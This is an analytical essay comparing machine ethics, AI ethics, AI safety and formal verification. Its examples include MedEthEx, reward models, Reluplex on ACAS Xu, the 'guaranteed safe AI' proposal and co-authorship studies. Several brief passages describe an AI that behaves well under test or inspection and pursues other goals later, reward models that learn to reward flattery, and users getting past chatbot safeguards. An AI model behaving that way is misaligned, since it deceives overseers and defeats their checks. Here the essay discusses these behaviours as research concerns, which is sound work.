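Machine ethics and alignment also overlap in method. A classic machine ethics program and the standard method for training chatbots both learn from human judgments about pairs of options. The two fields differ in where they get their values, according to *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025). Machine ethics researchers mostly draw on moral philosophy, while alignment researchers doubt that people will agree on a moral theory and look for values that people share.

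Michael and Susan Anderson built the program MedEthEx with Chris Armen and described it in 2006. It deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a patient has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons began with three duties from medical ethics: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. They scored each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

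Suppose an irrational fear of medicine leads a patient to refuse an antibiotic that would probably save his life. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +1, with only +1 for autonomy because a decision made out of fear is only partly autonomous. The program uses the differences between the two actions' scores (+4, +4 and −2) and the ethicists' verdict that the worker should try again.

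The Andersons gave four judged cases to a learning program that searches for a logical rule consistent with every example. It found the rule that the worker should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. The scores they allowed made only 18 cases of this dilemma possible, and the rule gave the accepted answer in the 14 that the program hadn't been given.

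Preference learning, which Christiano and his colleagues used for the simulated robot's backflip, works the same way for a language model, except that paid raters choose between two written answers. A second network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to give any answer a numerical score. If one answer scores d points higher than another, the predicted chance that a person would prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Engineers then train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

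So both methods start from verdicts on particular cases, learn from the difference between two options, and apply the result to cases that nobody has judged. Both also depend on the people who make the judgments. The hospital could have used either method by asking ethicists or members of the public which of two patients should get a place.

The Andersons, however, relied on cases where ethicists agree. In *Towards Moral Machines*, they and their colleagues said they wanted a system based neither on "imperfect" human conduct nor on a ready-made ranking of laws. Companies mostly use paid raters, who often disagree. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

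The Andersons' rule fits in a sentence that a doctor can read and dispute. But they chose the duties in advance, so a consideration they left out, such as fairness to other patients, can't affect the answer. A reward model needs no such list and can handle requests on any subject, which is a large part of its commercial appeal. But whatever it has learned is spread over millions or billions of numbers, and it can learn to reward anything raters like, including flattery.

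The Andersons' work is correspondingly easier to check. They could go through all 18 cases, and they later tested a more general program, GenEth, by putting 28 questions to each of five ethicists, who agreed with it on 123 of the 140 answers. Engineers can likewise test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training. But these tests may miss faults that appear when engineers train a language model to score highly, because it may find answers unlike any that the raters saw. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward models, describes them as imperfect proxies for human intentions and warns that optimising one too hard can make the resulting model worse. Alignment's method for conveying values can therefore reproduce the fault in the hospital algorithm.

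Neither kind of check shows that a system is morally right, and neither does comparing MoralDM with most people's decisions. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that no benchmark could show this. Researchers often test systems on moral dilemmas, but philosophers devised those dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories, so there are no agreed answers. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer researchers to talk about "values", because the word makes people ask whose values they are. Their argument is a persuasive warning about what test scores mean, but it is no reason to stop testing, since a program that ethicists nearly always reject is probably a bad one.

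Some projects already belong to both fields. Vishwanath and Slavkovik give the example of Delphi, a model that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States. Its makers appealed to the philosopher John Rawls, and critics replied that the makers had left out his account of justice.

### Terms that seem to match

The hospital case helps show which terms from different fields mean the same thing. Roytburg and Miller pair transparency (here called "explainability") with interpretability, and accountability with oversight.

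| Term in AI ethics or machine ethics | Term in AI safety | Relation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy label | Proxy objective | Synonyms in most uses | "Label" is usual for forecasts, "objective" for systems that act |
| Label-choice bias | Misspecified objective | Overlap | Bias means that some group does worse; an objective can be equally bad for everyone |
| Explainability | Interpretability | Overlap | Reasons for the person affected, or an account of the model's internal workings |
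| Accountability | Oversight | Differ | Who must answer for harm, or who can notice and stop it |
| Auditing | Red-teaming | Overlap | Examining how a system treats people, or attacking it to make it fail |
| Decision principle | Reward model | Overlap | A rule that people can read, or a learned numerical score |

Explainability and interpretability are often used as synonyms, but neither would have been enough in the hospital case. A perfect account of the model's internal workings would have shown that it forecast costs competently. A patient who asked why she had been passed over could have learned that her predicted costs were low, but not why. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that such cases need a third kind of explanation, which covers the unequal health system that produced the data.

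Accountability and oversight overlap less, and the hospital had oversight without much accountability. Doctors reviewed the algorithm's suggestions and could enrol patients as they saw fit. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and the study's own test found no statistically significant difference between the two. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors' oversight therefore corrected little or none of the algorithm's bias. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, the algorithm had broken no regulator's rule, which left open who had to answer for the result, and more oversight of the same kind would not have settled that question.

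Sometimes a problem caused by work in one field is filed under another. Silva and Oduro cite studies that found toxic-language filters and alignment training harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. Both are meant to make models safer, but the researchers published their findings as ethics. An engineer who read only safety papers could miss evidence that a safety measure was hurting people.

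### Problems that don't overlap

Much of AI ethics has little to do with wrong objectives, because it studies harms that can arise even when a system does exactly what its makers intended. Some researchers study the pay and conditions of the people who label training data, or the use of artists' work without their consent. Others study surveillance. If a company made face recognition equally accurate for everyone, it would remove the disparity that Buolamwini and Gebru found, but the police could then track dark-skinned people more reliably.

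Some AI safety problems would not show up in a study of bias that compares how a model treats different groups. A model might behave well while it appears to be under test and pursue a different goal later. Another might give a terrorist accurate instructions for making a pathogen, causing harm by doing what the user asked.

Machine ethics includes a long debate about whether a machine can be a moral agent. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders call anything a moral agent if it is capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. The hospital algorithm might qualify, but whether it does would not have changed which number it should predict.

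## Does software verification mean the same thing by "safety"?

People who verify software, engineers who certify aircraft and reactors, and AI safety researchers each mean something different by "safety". A proof that software is safe in the verifiers' sense can leave the other two groups with most of their work still to do.

### Three definitions

In verification, a safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the two terms in 1977, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave them general definitions in 1985. The traffic lights at a crossroads need one of each:

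- Safety: the two roads never have a green light at the same time.
- Liveness: each road eventually gets a green light.

If both lights turn green at noon, they have broken the safety requirement, and nothing they do afterwards can undo it. Nobody can tell at any particular moment that they have broken the liveness requirement, because a red light might still change. In symbols, σ = s₀s₁s₂… is a run of the system, written as an infinite sequence of states, P is the set of runs that the requirement allows, and τ is any infinite continuation.

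- P is a safety property if ∀σ ∉ P ∃n ∀τ: s₀…sₙτ ∉ P. (Every forbidden run goes wrong at some definite point, and no continuation can put it right.)
- P is a liveness property if ∀s₀…sₙ ∃τ: s₀…sₙτ ∈ P. (However a run begins, some continuation still meets the requirement.)

"Bad" here means whatever the person writing the requirement wants to rule out. "The program never prints the letter q" is a safety property, although printing a q harms nobody. Traffic lights that stay red forever satisfy the safety requirement, even if they hold up an ambulance.

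Safety engineers use "safety" to mean "freedom from unacceptable risk", the wording of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of sudden death from other accidents. A reactor can meet that goal and still have an accident, but in software verification a single violation is enough to show that a program does not satisfy a safety property.

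AI safety researchers use "safety" to mean preventing harm from AI, and they have no agreed threshold. The *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts published in January 2025, defines safety as "avoiding harmful outputs" and sets no limit on how many there may be or how harmful. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists which research would do most to reduce severe harm, and had to set their own threshold for severe harm of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. They compare this threshold to the nuclear goals, although it only defines which harms count as severe and doesn't limit how likely a death may be, as the nuclear goals do.

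### How to prove something about a neural network

A neural network is hard to verify because no programmer wrote its rules. It consists of layers of nodes, each of which multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights set in training and adds up the results. In a common design, the node passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to prove claims about networks of this kind that were ten times larger than any verified before.

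The test case was ACAS Xu, a system then in development to stop unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for the computers on board. Engineers had experimented with replacing the table with 45 small networks, which together needed less than three megabytes. Each network takes in the distance and direction of another aircraft (the "intruder"), its heading and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

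The researchers wanted to prove, among other claims, that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score, which is the winning one, if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Their program, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample. It treats the network as a list of equations, then adds the conditions on the input and the opposite of the claim, that "clear of conflict" does get the lowest score. Any set of numbers that satisfies the whole list is a counterexample. If none exists, the claim is true for every input in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

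The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, handles the weighted sums easily. The nodes are harder because each one computes max(0, x), which follows one equation when x is positive and another when it is not. Each network has 300 such nodes, so trying every combination would mean solving 2^300 separate problems, or about 2 × 10^90.

A toy network shows how a solver can avoid trying most combinations of node states. The network has one input x, two hidden nodes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and an output y = a − b. To check that y is positive whenever x is between 1 and 2, the solver looks for a counterexample where 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 0. Since x is at least 1, a must equal x and b must be 0, so y equals x and no counterexample exists. The range of x determines the state of both nodes, so the solver doesn't have to try other combinations.

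Reluplex works in a similar way on a larger scale. It lets a node's input and output disagree, then repairs the disagreements one by one. It splits a node, trying both possibilities, only after repairing it five times. Katz and his colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes settled all the others. The table gives the results for five of their ten main claims.

| Claim | Networks tested | Result |
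|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| In the same conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" never wins | 42 | Proved for all |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, a strong turn never wins | 1 | No answer in time |
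| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" (for some positions of the intruder) | 1 | Counterexample |

The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, because the network gave different advice from the table it was supposed to replace. The researchers expected retraining to fix it. The 35 counterexamples in the second row were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, which the researchers decided was acceptable, so the claim had been too strict.

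Reluplex could do only the verification. Validation, which meant deciding whether the claims were the right ones to prove, required people who knew how an aircraft should behave.

### Why a verified system can still do harm

The exact claim in the third row of the table covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying at more than 650 miles an hour. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. The sharpest turn the system can recommend is three degrees a second, which would make almost no difference. The network's advice is sensible but comes too late to help. The claim therefore doesn't prove that the aircraft will avoid a head-on collision, even though it sounds as if it does.

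Katz and his colleagues left it to future work to test whether following the advice prevents collisions. Bak and Tran (2022) tested this on the same set of networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to get a finite number of cases, then worked backwards from every near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. If a path led back to a point outside the system's range, they replayed the encounter on the original networks.

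They usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. This shows that a controller can pass a formal proof about its individual decisions and still cause a crash, because the proof doesn't cover what the aircraft does between decisions. The networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that any aircraft in service is dangerous.

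Bak and Tran's results also support the case for formal methods over testing alone. They simulated 150 million random encounters between aircraft at the same height, and the protected aircraft was flying at 452 feet a second or less in every near-collision. Working backwards, they found a near-collision at 882 feet a second. They also proved that the rounded version of the system avoids every near-collision when speeds are limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second.

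A proof about an AI system is therefore only as good as its specification and its model of how the system's output affects the world, and the proof can't establish that either is right. For example, a proof that the hospital algorithm forecast costs accurately would have been a proof of the wrong thing. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, has made the same point about its own mathematical research, describing formal proofs as especially strong evidence that still depends on uncertain assumptions.

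### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Each of the ACAS Xu networks has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest network in the field's 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the requirement in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182.

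The best programs now calculate a range for each node that is certain to contain its value. If the range for the output excludes the bad result, the proof is complete. Otherwise the program divides the problem into smaller ones and tries again. Reluplex still has successors, including *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends it to convolutional networks, a type widely used for images.

AI has begun to speed up this work. Developers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make the second-place program, vibecheck, in two months. It settled 3,108 problems. The winning program came from years of research by several universities.

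The requirements in the competition are much narrower than "do no harm". Many concern robustness, meaning that a tiny change to an image shouldn't change the label the network gives it. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained to make robustness easier to prove, labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. The winning program could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by less than 1% of its range.

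Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are harder to verify than simpler designs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of problems meant to encourage progress on verifying them. The designers deliberately made its two transformers shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have many billions.

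The verifiers can also be wrong. The 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, and the fourth-place program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding remains a problem, as it was for Reluplex, because many of the methods assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, a standard that the seL4 operating system core met in 2009.

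### "Guaranteed safe AI"

The most ambitious attempt to bring verification into AI safety was *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The group of 17 included David Dalrymple, the davidad who traced the history of "value alignment"; Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex; and Stuart Russell and other prominent AI safety researchers. They argued that testing can never justify high confidence in a powerful AI, because the testers may miss something. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

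They wanted AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade. Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

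The proposal draws on all three meanings of safety. Dalrymple and his colleagues use the methods of verification, but they say in a footnote that they don't mean "safety" in Alpern and Schneider's strict sense. Like safety engineers, they want society to decide how much risk is acceptable and write the answer into the specification. The harms they consider include human extinction.

Some of their examples are modest, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A household robot that provably never harms anyone is much harder, because somebody would have to define harm mathematically. An approximate definition might not be enough, since a capable system could satisfy it in ways nobody wanted. They suggest several partial solutions, including specifications that AI drafts and people check, and acknowledge that the problem is serious.

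Dalrymple and his colleagues first answer the obvious objection, that the world is too complicated to model, by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, so a useful guarantee over a long period needs an extremely accurate model.

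Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible if the danger is real. This is less convincing, because an AI could do great damage by correctly predicting the results of one plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan it might adopt. Their third reply is stronger. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes those assumptions explicit.

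Andrew Dickson extended this objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things, and that the most worrying threats involve systems, such as the human body, that nobody can model or measure in enough detail. The collision-avoidance case gives his argument some support. That system had seven inputs and five possible outputs, and its engineers understood the physics well, yet proofs about its decisions did not reveal the collisions.

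Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, has backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The three parts have progressed unevenly. The competition results show that verifiers are improving quickly, and vibecheck is modest evidence for the group's prediction that AI would make verification take less work. AI wrote the verifier in that case, but the group's plan also needs AI to write the proofs. The competition's problems also don't require modelling society or defining harm. The *International AI Safety Report* concluded in 2025 that general-purpose AI still had no quantitative guarantees like those in other safety-critical fields.

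### The safety engineers' complaint

Safety engineers have complained for years that "AI safety" ignores their discipline. In November 2018 someone posted a link to an AI safety researcher's website on a mailing list for system safety specialists. Ladkin (2018), in *AI and safety*, replied that the term "may or may not have anything to do with safety as we conceive it." He quoted a list of research topics that ran from poisoned training data to keeping superhuman AI aligned with human values, and objected that nothing in it was connected to injured people or damaged property. He wondered whether the researchers meant reliability. He and his colleagues had been pointing out the confusion between safety and reliability for three decades.

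He was judging a field by one paragraph from a website, and "reliability" describes some of its topics poorly, since an AI can be perfectly reliable while competently pursuing the wrong goal. But his complaint about the missing link to harm is fair, and others have developed it in more detail. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in a 2023 report for the security company Trail of Bits that AI researchers had confused safety with getting a system to do what its designers intended. She wanted developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate before assessing its risks, as the makers of self-driving cars do.

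*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the *International AI Safety Report*, makes the fullest case that a model can't be safe or unsafe by itself, because harm depends on the people, rules and machines around it. Dobbe relies on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who defines her subject as "the management of hazards". More reliable face recognition may be more dangerous if the people using it want to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation copes because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. So a reliable component is not enough for safety and not always necessary for it. The shared vocabulary of dependable computing also distinguishes reliability from safety.

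AI safety researchers have less reason to resist this argument than Dobbe suggests. Leveson's observation that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed is close to their own worry about misspecified goals. Dalrymple and his colleagues also recommend specifying safety for a whole system where possible, because it is easier to state what a self-driving car must not hit than to define correct behaviour for its object-recognition network. Dobbe acknowledges that the report recommends system safety, though not in its summary.

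The main reply to the engineers, which MIRI made in 2014, is that their methods were designed for systems whose uses and behaviour people can describe in advance. A general AI would be useful in an ever wider range of settings, so its makers couldn't list every requirement or build a test that covered them all. It might also behave well during an inspection because passing would help it achieve some other goal. Conventional software doesn't fail in this way, so a hazard analysis based on experience with it would probably miss the problem. An AI that misbehaves only when it isn't being inspected would also violate a fault tree's assumption that failures are independent, much more seriously than reactor pumps that share a power supply do.

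The reply is strongest against methods that need a complete specification. Leveson's approach doesn't need one, because her analysis starts from the accidents people want to prevent and works back to what could cause them. An engineer can add "the AI deceives its inspectors" to the list of causes once somebody has thought of it, but she can't easily estimate how likely it is, or list everything that could go wrong with a system that both writes software and gives medical advice.

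Dobbe accepts that general-purpose AI is too complex and opaque for ordinary safety engineering. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction, and that people should use simpler systems in many safety-critical settings. MIRI started from a similar difficulty and concluded that the world needed new theory. Dobbe's advice is good for a hospital or an airline, which can decide what to buy. It helps less against the danger MIRI had in mind, where a company builds the general system anyway and the people at risk have no say.

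## How separate are the researchers?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety seldom write papers together, and few of their papers discuss the other field at length. Two studies, from 2025 and 2026, measured this separation, though both probably overstate it. Interviews and fieldwork help explain how it came about.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller used their collection of conference papers to map who works with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and drew up two lists of keywords. The 114 safety keywords include "reward hacking", "red teaming" and "interpretability", and the 102 ethics keywords include "algorithmic bias", "predictive policing" and "human rights". Of these papers, 11,831 matched at least one keyword. They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

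They scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely safety, 2,959 purely ethics and 609 mixed. They scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Here a link joins two people who have written a paper together. They excluded everyone with only one paper in the collection, leaving 4,564 authors. Of the links between these authors, 83.1% joined two people from the same field.

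That number needs a baseline, because researchers who ignored field when choosing collaborators would still often work with someone from their own. The usual baseline is a null model, a randomised version of the data that shows what to expect if the groups made no difference. Roytburg and Miller ran two kinds, a thousand times each. In one, they kept the network as it was and assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but randomised whom the links led to. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either null model.

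The 83.1% is also higher than the figure for either field, which was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. This looks like a mistake, since an average can't exceed everything that goes into it, but the overall figure isn't an average. One set of formulas fits all three numbers, where S is the number of links between two safety authors, E the number between two ethics authors, and X the number between one of each:

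- Safety: S / (S + X) = 73.5%
- Ethics: E / (E + X) = 68.2%
- Overall: (S + E) / (S + E + X) = 83.1%

For every 100 links between the fields, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 83.1% of all links stayed within one field. More than a quarter of safety authors' links, and nearly a third of ethics authors' links, went to the other field. These shares are higher than the overall share of cross-field links because each such link is counted once for each field but only once in the overall figure. Still, if these authors had ignored field when they chose their partners, only about 51% of all links would have stayed within one field, far below the actual 83.1%.

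A more serious problem is how authors are assigned to fields. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as links between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can't be right. Someone who has written only pure safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, because that paper would have to be both. With exclusive authors alone, homophily would be 100% by definition. The cross-field links must therefore involve the 2,328 authors, 51% of the total, whose papers matched keywords from both lists. Presumably Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to one side, though they don't describe this step. With so many mixed authors, the clean line between the two groups is partly a product of the method. The 51% doesn't show that half of these people work in both fields, though, because an author of ten safety papers becomes "mixed"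 by using one ethics keyword once.

Some homophily is also built in, because every paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it. Suppose someone sorted the papers into two fields by tossing a coin, gave each author the label of most of their papers, and tossed again to break ties. Two co-authors with one shared paper and one other paper each would have the same label 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two authors with no shared papers. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, so the real network would show more homophily than the shuffled one even if the fields were meaningless. The effect must explain some of the gap between 51% and 83.1%, though probably not all of it.

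### How far apart the authors are

Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Within five steps, they could connect 16.9% of the pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with the 21.5% they expected from the shuffled labels. They conclude that the divide makes it harder to get from one field to the other, but their other results complicate this conclusion.

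| Steps allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author was more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics researchers seem to be about as far from one another as they are from safety researchers, perhaps because they come from so many disciplines. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field was only one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

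The 21.5% is also hard to reconcile with the table. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the network, so the expected figure should equal the average for all the labelled pairs, which is about 18.6% if only the exclusive authors had labels. The shuffle may have raised the figure by also giving labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more links. If the expected figure were 18.6%, the shortfall would be less than two points instead of nearly five.

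Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection between the fields depends on very few people needs a similar correction. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever their field, and only about five points of the concentration are related to the divide. The top 1%'s share fell to zero when Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, which they take as a sign of extreme fragility, but it also fell to zero in both null models. Better evidence comes from removing the 400 best-connected authors, which raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%. This suggests that well-connected people do more than their share of the cross-field work.

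All these results depend on the keywords. Roytburg and Miller sorted people by the words they use and found that people who use the same words tend to work together. Their safety list includes "explainability", so a paper on explaining loan refusals could count as pure safety if it used none of the ethics keywords. If two researchers studied the same fault in a hospital's software, and one wrote about "objective misspecification" and the other about "algorithmic bias", the study would put them in different fields. It therefore can't distinguish people who work on different problems from people who use different names for the same problem. That distinction matters most for the complaint about mixed vocabulary, since a search using only one list would miss the other field's papers in either case.

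They also did not compare ethics and safety with other neighbouring specialities. Researchers in computer vision and language processing may also write papers mostly with others in their own field, and few people would consider those two fields divided.

Co-authorship is also a demanding test, because people can read and use work by someone they have never written with. Roytburg and Miller preferred it to citations because a citation is an ambiguous sign of what the citing author thinks. They acknowledge that their results measure social separation, not necessarily a lack of intellectual exchange. *What holds AI safety together*, an online post by social science PhD students who mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers, leaves out citations for similar reasons. So neither map can show whether researchers in the two fields read each other's work.

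### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, addressed that question more directly by examining what researchers in each field wrote about the other. They grouped papers by source, which avoids most of the keyword problem. Their 1,775 ethics papers are all those published at FAccT and AIES since both conferences began in 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they extended an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers, to reach 1,780 papers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints.

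They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields, from not at all (1) to making them its central topic (4). Integration is how far the paper brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, and the combinations give four modes:

- **Disengagement** (low on both): the paper has little or nothing to say about the other field.
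- **Compartmentalised coexistence** (low engagement, high integration): the paper connects the concerns of both fields but avoids their disagreements.
- **Critical bridging** (high on both): the paper addresses the disagreements and looks for problems to work on together.
- **Radical confrontation** (high engagement, low integration): the paper attacks the other field's framing, for example by arguing that talk of future extinction obscures harms already happening.

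| Mode | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Of the 3,536 papers with full text available, 95.4% were disengaged from the other field. The two fields quarrel in public, but only 32 papers were confrontational, 26 of them from the ethics side.

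OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked it by scoring 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first placed in the three rarer modes and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, although most of these papers were the hard cases. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if convinced, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher numbers partly reflect how persuasive the model was, so the earlier ones are a better guide to its reliability.

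This matters more for the small categories than for the large one. Suppose 3% of the papers the model labelled as disengaged were misclassified, which a check of 100 papers could miss. About 100 more papers would then belong in the smaller categories. That could completely change the balance between confrontation and bridging, but disengagement would still account for more than 92% of the total.

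Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the model wasn't instructed to consider anyone's intentions. A paper got the lowest engagement score, 1, if it didn't address the other field, even if it covered that field's topics. In an example from the instructions, an ethics paper on learning from human feedback, the method behind chatbots, scores 1 unless it also discusses safety researchers' positions.

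Many of the papers had no reason to discuss the other field. The safety collection includes a 2011 article on making a learning robot more robust, which doesn't discuss AI ethics but was published seven years before FAccT and AIES existed. A purely technical paper that doesn't mention the other field is evidence of a divide only if that field had something relevant to offer, such as an earlier solution to the same problem or evidence that the method would hurt someone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't test for that, and the 95.4% figure would probably be high for any two specialities.

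But technical papers aren't always as neutral as they look. About a fifth of the disengaged papers proposed ways to make systems robust, for instance against attackers, while none of the papers that bridged or confronted did. Some of that work probably needs the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. An engineer who thinks only about robustness could weaken people's privacy without noticing.

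The fields look less separate by a simpler measure, which is whether a paper mentions the other field at all. The model classified 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers as never referring to the other field or its literature. Most references in the remaining papers are brief, and papers with only brief references still count as disengaged. But these references do show that many researchers know the other field exists, and safety researchers seem to refer to ethics more often than ethics researchers refer to safety.

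### What both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the fields' subjects. They drew up lists of the risks and remedies that each field writes about, and one of them then went through the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned every paper up to three categories. Nobody repeated this work independently, so the boundaries between categories reflect one person's judgement. They identified seven shared risks:

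- models that people can't interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements for a system
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- inadequate governance
- too little openness about training data
- data that changes after training
- malicious use

The shared remedies include learning human values and preferences, preventing misuse, improving how people and AI work together, explaining models, and studying the mathematics behind them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call learning human values and preferences perhaps the most striking of these, and it is the overlap between MedEthEx and reward models on a larger scale.

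Safety and ethics researchers often approach the same subject differently. When data changes after training, safety researchers tend to ask whether the system still performs well, and ethics researchers whether it is still fair. Both worry about models whose weights anyone can download, but safety researchers mostly study how people might misuse them, while ethics researchers pay more attention to who is liable for the harm.

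Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Only the ethics papers dealt much with racial disparity, facial recognition, or what people can do to contest an automated decision. Backdoor attacks, AI systems that improve themselves, and life after artificial general intelligence came up almost only in the safety papers.

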